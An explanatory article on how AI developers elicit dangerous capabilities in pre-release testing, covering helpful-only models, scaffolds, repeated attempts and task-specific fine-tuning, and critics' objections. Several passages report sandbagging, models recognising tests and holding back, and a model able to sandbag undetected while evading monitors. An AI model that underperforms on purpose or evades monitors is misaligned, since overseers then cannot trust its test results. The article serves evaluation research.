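# Helpful-only models and agent scaffolding as evidence that AI developers tested dangerous capabilities hard enough

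## What capability elicitation is and why a low score needs it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, run these tests before release and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. When the scores are low, the developer usually concludes that the model cannot do the dangerous thing or falls short of a stated threshold (an inability claim). For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the family's three models reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

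Capability elicitation is getting a model to perform as well as it can on such a test, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign under the European Union's AI Act, defines the goal as measuring the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The same model can score very differently depending on how much elicitation testers do. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves the score well below what more or better elicitation would reach, and it may lead a developer to publish an inability claim about a model that has the ability. Developers and their critics disagree about whether the elicitation in current system cards is good enough to rule this out.

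### From a threat to a release decision

An evaluation starts from a threat, meaning a particular actor and a particular harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking what the actor already has and which missing piece the model would supply. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does little for someone with no centrifuges.

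The developer then writes down a threshold. OpenAI, for example, rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

No developer can responsibly test that directly, so testers build substitutes. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks a capability evaluation into four steps:

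1. Specify a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors a model would insert into company code each month.
2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it.
3. Elicit the best performance the model might give on the proxy.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy result to a bound on the original metric.

The developer compares that bound with the threshold and decides whether to release the model, and under what safeguards.

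Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, from 2024, shows the whole sequence on a small scale. One threat was a model that could gather resources, exploit security flaws, deceive people and keep itself running with nobody able to stop it. Anthropic chose five proxy tasks, including stealing access keys from a mock online service and writing a simple program that spreads itself across unprotected machines, and gave the model the relevant tools. It set a warning threshold in advance, which the model would reach if it passed at least half of the tasks, with a pass meaning at least one success in ten attempts. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the family, failed at least three of the five. Results in biology and cybersecurity were similarly low, and Anthropic placed the family at ASL-2, a level on its risk scale that calls for lighter protections than ASL-3.

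The same procedure can lead to stricter conditions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections after the model clearly beat its predecessor on some proxy tasks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A developer may also decline to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for its upcoming Astra model, and it later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. Weak elicitation does little damage in such a case, because the developer already treats the model as dangerous, but it matters when a developer concludes that a model is below the threshold and relaxes its safeguards.

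### Why a failure proves less than a success

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can write a working exploit for a memory flaw in a small server program. The testers give the model the source code, ask for an exploit and run the result. The model guesses the memory address of a certain value incorrectly, so the exploit only crashes the program. The same thing happens in all twenty attempts, and the model scores zero. An engineer then connects the same model to a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its memory. The model runs the server, reads the correct address at the moment of the crash, changes one number in the exploit and gets in. Its weights, the numbers set by training, have not changed. The score of zero measured what the model could do without a debugger, which any attacker would have provided.

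Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but failing one doesn't set an upper bound. A model that fails might still complete the task with further training, a new scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent) or some other way of using it.

Let *S* be the measured score, *T* the score that would count as dangerous, and *G* the further gain that better elicitation would bring. Leaving aside luck and faulty tests, *G* cannot be negative, so a model with *S* ≥ *T* has the dangerous capability. If *S* < *T*, the inability claim holds only if *S* + *G* < *T*, that is, if *G* is smaller than the margin *T* − *S*. The testers know *S* and *T*, but they have to argue for their estimate of *G*. If the threshold is 50 percent, a model that scores 10 percent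 would reach it only if better elicitation added 40 points. A model that scores 45 percent would need only 5 more, so the inability claim then depends on how good the elicitation was.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the Claude 3 card. Opus did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some biological design tests, which Anthropic took as a sign that it might have under-elicited Opus. It explained that it had built extra margin into its thresholds for this reason. That is sensible as long as *G* is small relative to the margin, but the card does not estimate *G*.

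The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, recently tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and reported the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every one. AISI described the results as minimum capabilities, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds its caveat that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve them. The caveat matters little for Astra, which got in anyway, but it leaves open whether Sol could break in under better conditions. The runs establish that Sol failed with this scaffold and this budget, and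 a stronger claim would need evidence that neither was limiting its performance.

Successes also need careful interpretation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, and the network had no human defenders. Astra succeeded under those conditions, which falls short of showing that it could break into any well-run company.

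### Standing in for an attacker, and checking that the model is not holding back

Barnett and Thiergart say that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model optimally. No developer could make an inability claim that had to cover everything any procedure could ever draw out of a model. Most claims are narrower, and how much elicitation they need depends on its purpose. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes.

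In "human-bounding" elicitation, testers try to get at least as much out of the model as a person who wants to misuse it could, so *G* need only include gains within that person's reach. Redwood Research describes checking this as a comparison of the testers' labour and skills with the attackers'. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. The comparison is harder when the attacker is a state with its own specialists. It is also harder once a developer publishes a model's weights, because attackers can then use any improvement in scaffolding or training published later. The EU code applies the same standard, under which developers should match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk.

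"Generalization-bounding" elicitation addresses the risk that a model does worse in testing than it later does in use. An input it receives only after release might unlock better performance. Or the model might be sandbagging, deliberately underperforming because it has inferred that a high score would have consequences. The EU code lists this danger separately from ordinary under-elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart consider it the more serious problem, because a misaligned system acting on its own could use abilities that no human tester had found. Comparing the testers' skill with an attacker's does not address this danger.

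A low score can therefore be adequate for one purpose but not the other. Suppose a model secretly writes broken exploits for everyone who asks. A skilled team of testers would fail to get working exploits from it, and so would less skilled criminals, provided the model treated them the same way. The score might still support the claim about misuse, but it would give no support to a claim that the model could not attack a network on its own.

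### What each technique is for

Helpful-only training produces a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Testers can use it to measure what an attacker could do after getting around the refusals, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat them. The training also partly prevents the model from holding back on tests. Redwood Research argues that it should remove any bad habit that appears both during the training and in the test, such as a general aversion to harmful tasks. But a model that sandbagged only on a few strategically important tests could still do so after the training.

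Testers give a model tools and a scaffold mainly to match what an attacker could use. A tool may be a command line, a web browser or the debugger in the example above. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts and memory and runs it in a loop, so that it can act, see the result and try again. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also includes set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work, and notes that malicious actors differ in the skill and computing power they could apply to such methods. A scaffold on its own offers little protection against sandbagging, because a model that is trying to fail can still do so when it has tools.

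Allowing repeated attempts also makes a test more realistic, because an attacker seldom has to succeed the first time. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries. In best-of-k, a selector or scorer ranks the *k* attempts and the testers keep only the top one. Pass@k suits tasks where success is obvious, such as breaking into a machine with an exploit. Where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones, as with a laboratory protocol, pass@k overstates the model's usefulness to an attacker, and best-of-k is closer to what an attacker could use. More attempts will expose a model that holds back occasionally, but not one that always does.

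The reasoning budget is the amount of text (counted in tokens, or word fragments), time or tool use that a model may use on one attempt. It should also match what an attacker could use, because a tight limit can by itself make a model fail. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget. If AISI had stopped every run at five hours, it would have recorded all twelve successes as failures, even though almost any criminal could afford the median run.

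Task-specific fine-tuning means training the model further on tasks like the dangerous one, then testing it on tasks kept out of the training set. It can serve both purposes. It represents an attacker who has the weights or can pay the developer for a fine-tuning service. For a closed model, it gives the testers an advantage most attackers lack, though Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage lasts only while the developer keeps the weights from being stolen. It is also the most direct remedy for sandbagging, because training can penalise underperformance wherever it appears. According to Redwood Research, this remedy works only if a model that would sandbag on the test also sandbags on the training tasks, and if the training then removes the behaviour.

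### How the helpful-only model became a test object

Refusal and inability both count as failures in a test score. A model trained to refuse requests about weapons will do badly on a weapons test whatever it knows, so developers needed a way to distinguish refusal from inability. In the Claude 3 card, Anthropic reported running its catastrophic-risk tests on a "lower-refusal version" of Opus. It tested in several rounds, some on versions from earlier in training, and included a model very close to the release candidate that had harmlessness training.

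The term was loosely defined at first. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that Anthropic had used "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 without clearly defining them. OpenAI had reported results for its o1 model both before and after safety measures, while Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safety measures. The analysis recommended testing models without safeguards, to see what capabilities an attacker might reach, as well as finished models, to see whether the safeguards work.

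By July 2025, the EU code asked developers to give evaluation teams the model versions with the fewest safety measures, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists", which leaves developers free not to make one. In 2026, Anthropic listed "Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals" as a separate model variant in a risk report. Testing also continued on snapshots, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card's description of a check for sandbagging and refusals on 1,000 transcripts, drawn partly from two such snapshots and the final one.

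Reports still vary in how they describe the model tested. AISI tested the Astra models "with cyber safeguards disabled", which could mean a model without refusal training or an ordinary model with its external filters switched off. The ordinary model would still have its own tendency to refuse.

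## The developers' case: refusal-free models, tools, repeated attempts and long reasoning

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with filters that block requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights, went to a small number of trusted partners without the relevant filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests of the underlying model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

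### What the developers report

Anthropic ran its automated CB-1 tests on a helpful-only snapshot from earlier in training. The experts who probed the model for dangerous help in biology generally used such a snapshot too, with web search, research tools and extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. Anthropic ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final Mythos 5 because it judged that refusals would not lower the model's scores on those tests. It did not compare the two versions directly, but it expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. It also considers the helpful-only version's remaining refusals too few to affect its conclusions.

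For Claude Opus 5, a later model, Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests in this area. It ran them on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and for each test it reported the highest score across the snapshots as an estimate of the model's "capability ceiling". Using the highest score helps because training can damage a skill as well as improve it. The final snapshot may do worse than an earlier one, and the earlier score then suggests that someone could recover the skill. But the highest score will still be too low if a shared problem, such as a poor scaffold, lowers every snapshot's score.

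In one test, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a day of tool use and two million tokens to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly, and sampled eight attempts. In another, on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic added a condition in which the model first received eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. The model could learn from these without any change to its weights, so the condition falls somewhere between prompting and fine-tuning. Anthropic lists no task-specific fine-tuning among its biology tests for either model. It also says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so any skill the model has there probably comes from general improvement.

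OpenAI makes a bolder claim about reasoning budgets in its August update on GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. It says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but tests ordinary safety behaviour, such as responses to disallowed requests, at the lowest setting because most people use the models that way. Maximum effort is a sensible choice for capability tests, since it probably gives the best result among the reasoning settings OpenAI offers. But that result is not an upper bound, because a different scaffold, more attempts or further training could improve on it. AISI described its own results for Sol as minimum capabilities.

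OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with public and private automated benchmarks and expert assessments, and concluded that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. When testers push Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it can also sandbag undetected, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's conclusions and describes further tests by outside groups, including AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The table compares these accounts.

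| Developer and model | Elicitation and testing | Conclusion | Developer's own qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Helpful-only snapshot for expert probing, human trials and CB-1 tests; final model for automated CB-2 tests; extended thinking, web search, research tools | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version, with the highest score reported; eight attempts on some tasks; up to 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | Getting the most scientific help from a model is error-prone even for experts |
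| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (August) | Includes maximum reasoning effort | Treated as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry; below High in self-improvement | Maximum effort meant as an upper bound |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Includes public and private benchmarks and expert assessments | Critical in cybersecurity | Can sandbag undetected when pushed to evade monitors |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi | Includes tests by outside groups | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry and in self-improvement | More signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra |

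### Why a prompted helpful-only model might be enough

Redwood Research describes how a developer could argue for relying on such methods without task-specific fine-tuning. The developer would try to show that a helpful-only model, given good prompts and a scaffold, will do about as well on the test as it could after release.

The developer first lists the ways in which a model might underperform when prompted. Redwood Research names sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks that persists despite the developer's attempt to train a purely helpful model, and imitation of humans, and says there may be others. A model that has learned from human writing may answer as a person would, even where another approach would work better. For example, a tester might ask it to fool a probe, which is a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The model might write what a person would say in reply,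 without working out how to change the activity that the probe reads.

The developer then argues that helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours. Redwood Research calls underperformance "unconcentrated" if a model that underperforms in the dangerous test would probably also underperform during helpful-only training. For example, a model may tend to leave out useful details whenever a question concerns toxins or explosives. If the training includes some dangerous questions, the model will answer those poorly too, and the training will penalise the poor answers until the habit fades. Because the habit is general, the training set need not contain the exact task used in the test.

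What remains should be underperformance confined to a few tests, and the developer has to argue that this is unlikely. The main worry is sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence against it:

- The model cannot work out a sandbagging strategy when asked.
- Its scores continue the trend set by earlier models.
- Its successes and failures look normal, with more failures on harder questions.

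To pass as a weaker model, a sandbagging model has to know which questions a weaker model would miss. Suppose a model could answer 60 percent of the questions in a biology test but deliberately scores only 20 percent. If it chooses at random which questions to get wrong, it will miss some easy ones and answer some hard ones, and the testers may notice.

Redwood Research adds that if a sandbagging model underperforms on only a few tasks, its scores there will stand out from the rest, but if it underperforms on many, training is more likely to remove the behaviour. A model that hid its research ability everywhere would have to keep doing so while a large number of engineers were trying to make it better at research.

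This argument is good for refusals, which tend to appear across many requests, so training has many chances to find and remove them. It is weaker for human imitation, because helpful-only training may itself use human demonstrations or ratings, and can then reward a model for working as people do. Redwood Research points out that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent trained to copy those participants might have done worse. Long reasoning budgets and repeated attempts give a model a chance to find its own methods, but the argument gives no reason to think that helpful-only training would teach it to use them.

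Redwood Research's argument about sandbagging is also out of date. It concerned the generation of models tested on RE-Bench, which Redwood judged barely capable of the deceptive reasoning involved, so it concluded that prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. A developer can no longer say this of GPT-6 Astra, given what OpenAI found when it pushed the model to evade its monitors. The case now has to rest on evidence that models don't sandbag unprompted, and there is some. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and Anthropic found no sandbagging in Opus 5 when it looked for it with automated monitoring. Both companies also report that their models sometimes recognise tests, which makes good behaviour during testing less reassuring.

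Trends in scores can suggest that tests understated a model's capabilities, but they seldom prove it. On OpenAI's tests for the High biology threshold, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi notes that an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. The two sets of tests may also have measured different skills, and SecureBio found that some scores rose and others fell. Redwood Research warns that many capabilities improve unpredictably, so a break in the trend may not mean that the tests missed anything.

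### Cost, skill and safety margins

Helpful-only models also have practical advantages. Redwood Research calls the method convenient because a developer can test many capabilities with one model. With task-specific fine-tuning, each capability needs its own training examples and held-out tasks. A developer with five biology tests and four snapshots would need up to twenty training runs, all in the weeks before a release. The training examples could also be hazardous, since a good set for weapons work would contain detailed instructions that nobody should be collecting.

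Another argument is that most people who might misuse the model have less skill and time than the testers. Redwood Research adds that the testers' advantage can last even as public methods improve. The testers can read the same papers as the misusers. As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, they can also repeat the tests when a better scaffold appears and tighten access if the scores rise.

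Anthropic's chemistry tests give this some support. According to Anthropic, the experts who probed Mythos 5 found that it helped more with scientific tasks when the user had more expertise and more effort went into elicitation. A novice would therefore tend to get less out of it than the company's specialists did. That is reassuring about CB-1, where the feared user has a basic technical background, but much less so about CB-2, where the feared user is a well-funded team that may include chemists as good as the testers. Anthropic also thinks that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. With the weights, the state could fine-tune the model as it liked.

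A developer can also leave a safety margin. Redwood Research accepts that elicitation can leave some underperformance, provided the margin between the measured score *S* and the dangerous score *T* is larger than the gain *G* that elicitation missed. Weak models such as Claude 3 Opus left some room for mistakes in testing.

Recent models leave much less room to claim that they are below the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.59, while human experts averaged 0.221. It fell short on a test of designing DNA that would evade the checks used by companies that make DNA to order, succeeding for 7 of 10 pathogens when even the lower level of concern requires all 10. None of these marks is itself the CB-1 threshold, but Anthropic doesn't claim that Opus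 5 is below it.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 or Opus 5 reaches CB-1, so it treats both as if they do. It applies the protections it would use for a model that had definitely crossed the threshold, including real-time filters on requests, limits on who can be exempted from them, and security against theft of the weights. OpenAI likewise decided to "treat" the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, and later did the same with the GPT-5.6 family in both that area and cybersecurity. "Treat" leaves open the possibility that the models fall short of the threshold. By GPT-6.2, OpenAI was more definite, saying that the models "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry.

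Precautionary classification removes most of the need for elicitation at that threshold, since a test that misses some of the model's ability won't lead to weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it may go into less detail in such cases, because the overall assessment depends less on whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra, based on test results and expert views, worked in a similar way.

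Developers don't assume the worst about everything because this method has drawbacks. In Anthropic's apps, an older model answers when Fable 5's filters detect a restricted topic. When outside developers use the model through their own software, the filters block the request unless those developers have set up a fallback. Anthropic says it put wide coverage first so it could launch sooner, and that it still has to make the filters more precise. Some legitimate biologists and security engineers have presumably lost access to useful help. The drawbacks would probably be greater at a higher threshold, so the developer still has a reason to show that the model falls short of it.

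Anthropic takes a precautionary approach at CB-1, so the burden of proof shifts to CB-2, where it does claim that Mythos 5 lacks the capability. The company calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It believes that the model without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. The strongest sign that the model might reach CB-2 came from a trial in which two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed every team of specialists. Anthropic argues, however, that the model is too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts.

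Mythos 5's weakness at producing new ideas depends partly on elicitation. The chemistry testers reported that the model had difficulty going beyond the published literature on threats "without specialized prompting", which suggests that better prompts got more original work out of it. A state weapons programme could spend months finding such prompts. The evidence of weakness may be sound, but for CB-2 it matters how much of the weakness would remain after that effort, and testing a helpful-only model with search tools doesn't show this.

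The outcome also depends on where the developer puts the next threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier system card, thezvi objects that Anthropic narrowed CB-2 from models that significantly help threat actors to models that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic called the change a clarification in the card, but thezvi considers it a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the model would seem to have crossed the older threshold as thezvi describes it, even without better elicitation. There are reasons to prefer a narrower threshold, since a model can help experts without making a new weapon possible, but a reader comparing inability claims across cards has to check whether *T* has changed as well as *S*.

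OpenAI is approaching the same position in biology. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of High and Critical biological capabilities. Both GPT-6.2 models are at High, so the open question is whether they are Critical. The company says it has begun to prepare for crossing that threshold and is developing four scenarios for closer study. It has also added tests closer to real research. In one of them, described in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model must predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have memorised them. OpenAI calls this test exploratory. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has no further inability claim to defend for a model already at Critical, because that is the highest level on its scale.

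At the highest capability thresholds, prompted tests may no longer support the claim that a model falls below them. Anthropic used to treat failure on a set of AI research tasks as evidence that a model could not greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 passes the human performance thresholds on all but two of these tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them. It now argues that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its research staff, who used the model extensively before release, and that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. This evidence has an advantage over a benchmark because skilled staff used the model for real work and had every reason to get as much as they could from it. But it is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic publishes only some of its measures of research speed and gives commercial reasons for withholding the rest.

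### Inferring from a stronger model

A developer can also avoid much of the testing by comparing a new model with an earlier one. If Mythos 5 is below CB-2, and Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at the relevant work, then Opus 5 is below CB-2 too. Anthropic used this reasoning about automated research for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, each of which came after a more capable model. It tested Mythos 5 against the threshold directly because Mythos 5 was more capable than any model before it.

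The inference depends on the two models' ranking holding under good elicitation. Anthropic has argued that Mythos 5's measured score plus its missing gain is below *T*. The same conclusion follows for Opus 5 if its measured score plus its missing gain is no higher than Mythos 5's total. A lower measured score for Opus 5 would not establish this, because the testers might have under-elicited it more than they did Mythos 5.

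Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on a few. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic therefore needed other evidence that Opus 5 was the weaker model, and found it in a small experiment on protein design.

Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project without human help. The project was to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the closely related GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early snapshot of Opus 5 twice, at different levels of reasoning effort. One run stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and produced 17 unranked designs. The other produced nothing and went silent for its last 8 hours. Anthropic attributes the failures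 to loops of self-checking, in which the model kept building and debugging ways to verify its work and neglected the design task.

Opus 5's poor result comes from only three runs of an early snapshot. On the automated tests, Anthropic reported the best score from several snapshots, which errs on the side of caution, but here a poor result from an early snapshot supports the less cautious conclusion. A scaffold that limited the time for checking, or a person who looked in every few hours, might also have got Opus 5 back to designing proteins. The gain that the test missed could therefore be large for Opus 5 and small for Mythos 5, which finished the job unaided.

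Other results point the same way. When Anthropic gave both models the graded reports and more time in the RNA test, Opus 5 fell behind on all but one measure. On two tests of writing exploits, thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that it was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but behind with six hours. Opus 5 was therefore probably worse at long projects under the conditions Anthropic used. It is less clear whether the cause is a limit on its ability or a tendency that a better scaffold would correct.

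If Anthropic was wrong to place the stronger model, Mythos 5, below CB-2, it also loses its main reason for placing Opus 5 there. Because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 5 did not advance the frontier, it held no expert red-teaming sessions or human trials with it, even though a human trial had given the strongest sign that Mythos 5 might reach CB-2.

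## The critics' case: fine-tuning, expert hours and effort curves are missing

Critics object that a list of techniques doesn't show that a developer tried hard enough, because it gives no estimate of *G*, the further gain that better elicitation would bring. They seldom dispute that developers use the techniques they list. Suppose two companies both report a helpful-only model, a command line and ten attempts per task, but one had an engineer set up the test in an afternoon, while the other had a team spend two months reading failed runs and fixing what went wrong. Their system cards could describe the testing in the same words, even though the first company may have missed most of what its model can do.

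Critics also place the burden of proof on the developer. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post by the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman, gives a company two ways to show that a model is safe, which are to show that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe even if it has them. Outsiders can't easily check the first claim, because the company holds the weights, the helpful-only version and the records of what its testers tried. If critics had to prove under-elicitation first, the companies that disclosed least would be the hardest to challenge.

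In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud describes tests he worked on with a team at Anthropic. He calls it "a really hard claim to support" that a model won't be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions. The critics mostly ask for evidence about the size of *G*, and their proposals don't require certainty.

### Stein-Perlman's checklist and his review

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) collects existing recommendations into a list of good practice. It says developers should test a helpful-only version with no filters running, after general fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. They should also give the model a scaffold and suitable tools, allow many attempts where an attacker would have them, and read transcripts to find and fix failures unrelated to ability.

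The list also includes publishing the details, or at least demonstrating that the developer's elicitation is good. A company that wants to keep its scaffold secret can run the same model in the best public scaffold and compare the scores. It can also test its own scaffold on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems, and compare the result with those of public scaffolds. OpenAI had run its o1 model in Agentless, the public scaffold Stein-Perlman considered best for a version of SWE-bench. Such comparisons would expose a poor scaffold, but matching the public baseline doesn't rule out gains from a better one.

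Anthropic later conceded part of the complaint. Stein-Perlman quotes the company as saying that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques" such as best-of-k or chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in steps before answering. Anthropic believed the effect on its scores was small.

The 2026 system cards show that developers now do much of what the 2024 list recommended, and the dispute has moved to practices the list treated as minor or omitted. Stein-Perlman counted further training on similar tasks as a "bonus". A commenter objected that machine-learning researchers routinely use such training to find the most a general model can do on a task, and said he would suspect a tester who skipped it of not wanting the full answer. The list does include curves, but they plot scores against the computing power used in training, so that a developer can forecast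 its next model's performance. It omits how scores rise with elicitation effort and how many hours the testers worked.

In June 2025 Stein-Perlman reviewed the latest reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and concluded that they mostly did not support the companies' claims. He objected mainly to how the companies drew conclusions from test scores. OpenAI judged that its o3 model was just short of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. Yet o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, and OpenAI did not say what result would have changed this judgment. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison.

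Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but this gave little reassurance because Anthropic had already said that Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities. In his later post on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman wrote that the companies had claimed their models lacked dangerous capabilities but "certainly didn't show that".

His evidence on elicitation was thinner. The evaluation group METR had scored more than twice as high as Anthropic with the same model on some AI research tasks, and OpenAI and Anthropic had allowed only one attempt per task in their own research tests. He had earlier noted that Google researchers raised one of Meta's cyber scores from 5 to 100 percent with basic techniques. But he called his examples from the reports cherry-picked and said that public information didn't allow systematic analysis. This supports his complaint about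 disclosure. It also weakens his wider conclusion that reported capabilities are substantially below the true ones, because a few chosen failures show that large gaps occur but not how large the gap usually is.

### OpenAI's commitment to fine-tune

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, surveyed whether companies test model versions trained for a specific dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025). He found that only OpenAI had committed to this, and public reports did not make clear that it was following through. He argued that every leading company should run such tests, and that those unable or unwilling to do so could still make smaller improvements.

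A commenter on the survey adds that companies sometimes already have versions of their models specialised for a domain and don't seem to test those either. These would be the cheapest fine-tuned models to test because the company has already paid to train them. Another commenter, Daniel, had been on a team that helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022. He was surprised and sad that task-specific fine-tuning was "still not the norm". He had told colleagues at the time that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them, and they had assured him it eventually would.

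*Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces an April 2025 Financial Times article in which Cristina Criddle reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned an older, less capable model for its tests of dangerous capabilities. According to the article, OpenAI had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after the same fine-tuning. The Decoder writes that the safety report for o3-mini says GPT-4o could solve a biological task after fine-tuning, but gives no such result for a newer model. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning, and that it was confident its methods were the best it could do.

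OpenAI revised its safety framework the same month. Fortune (2025) reports that the new version no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

OpenAI did run such tests later that year on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it was about to publish. It fine-tuned the model as a malicious user might, to see whether the model would exceed the company's dangerous-capability thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's guidelines defined the review's deliberately narrow scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get the company's approval for its public account.

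Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-120b can fine-tune it, so the test imitates something attackers can do. Fewer attackers could fine-tune a closed model, but Adler's criticism still applies to Anthropic's 2026 biology tests because the company takes seriously the risk that a state could steal its weights.

### How much three reports disclosed

Stein-Perlman had relied on examples, but in October *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) systematically compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It judged each against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write.

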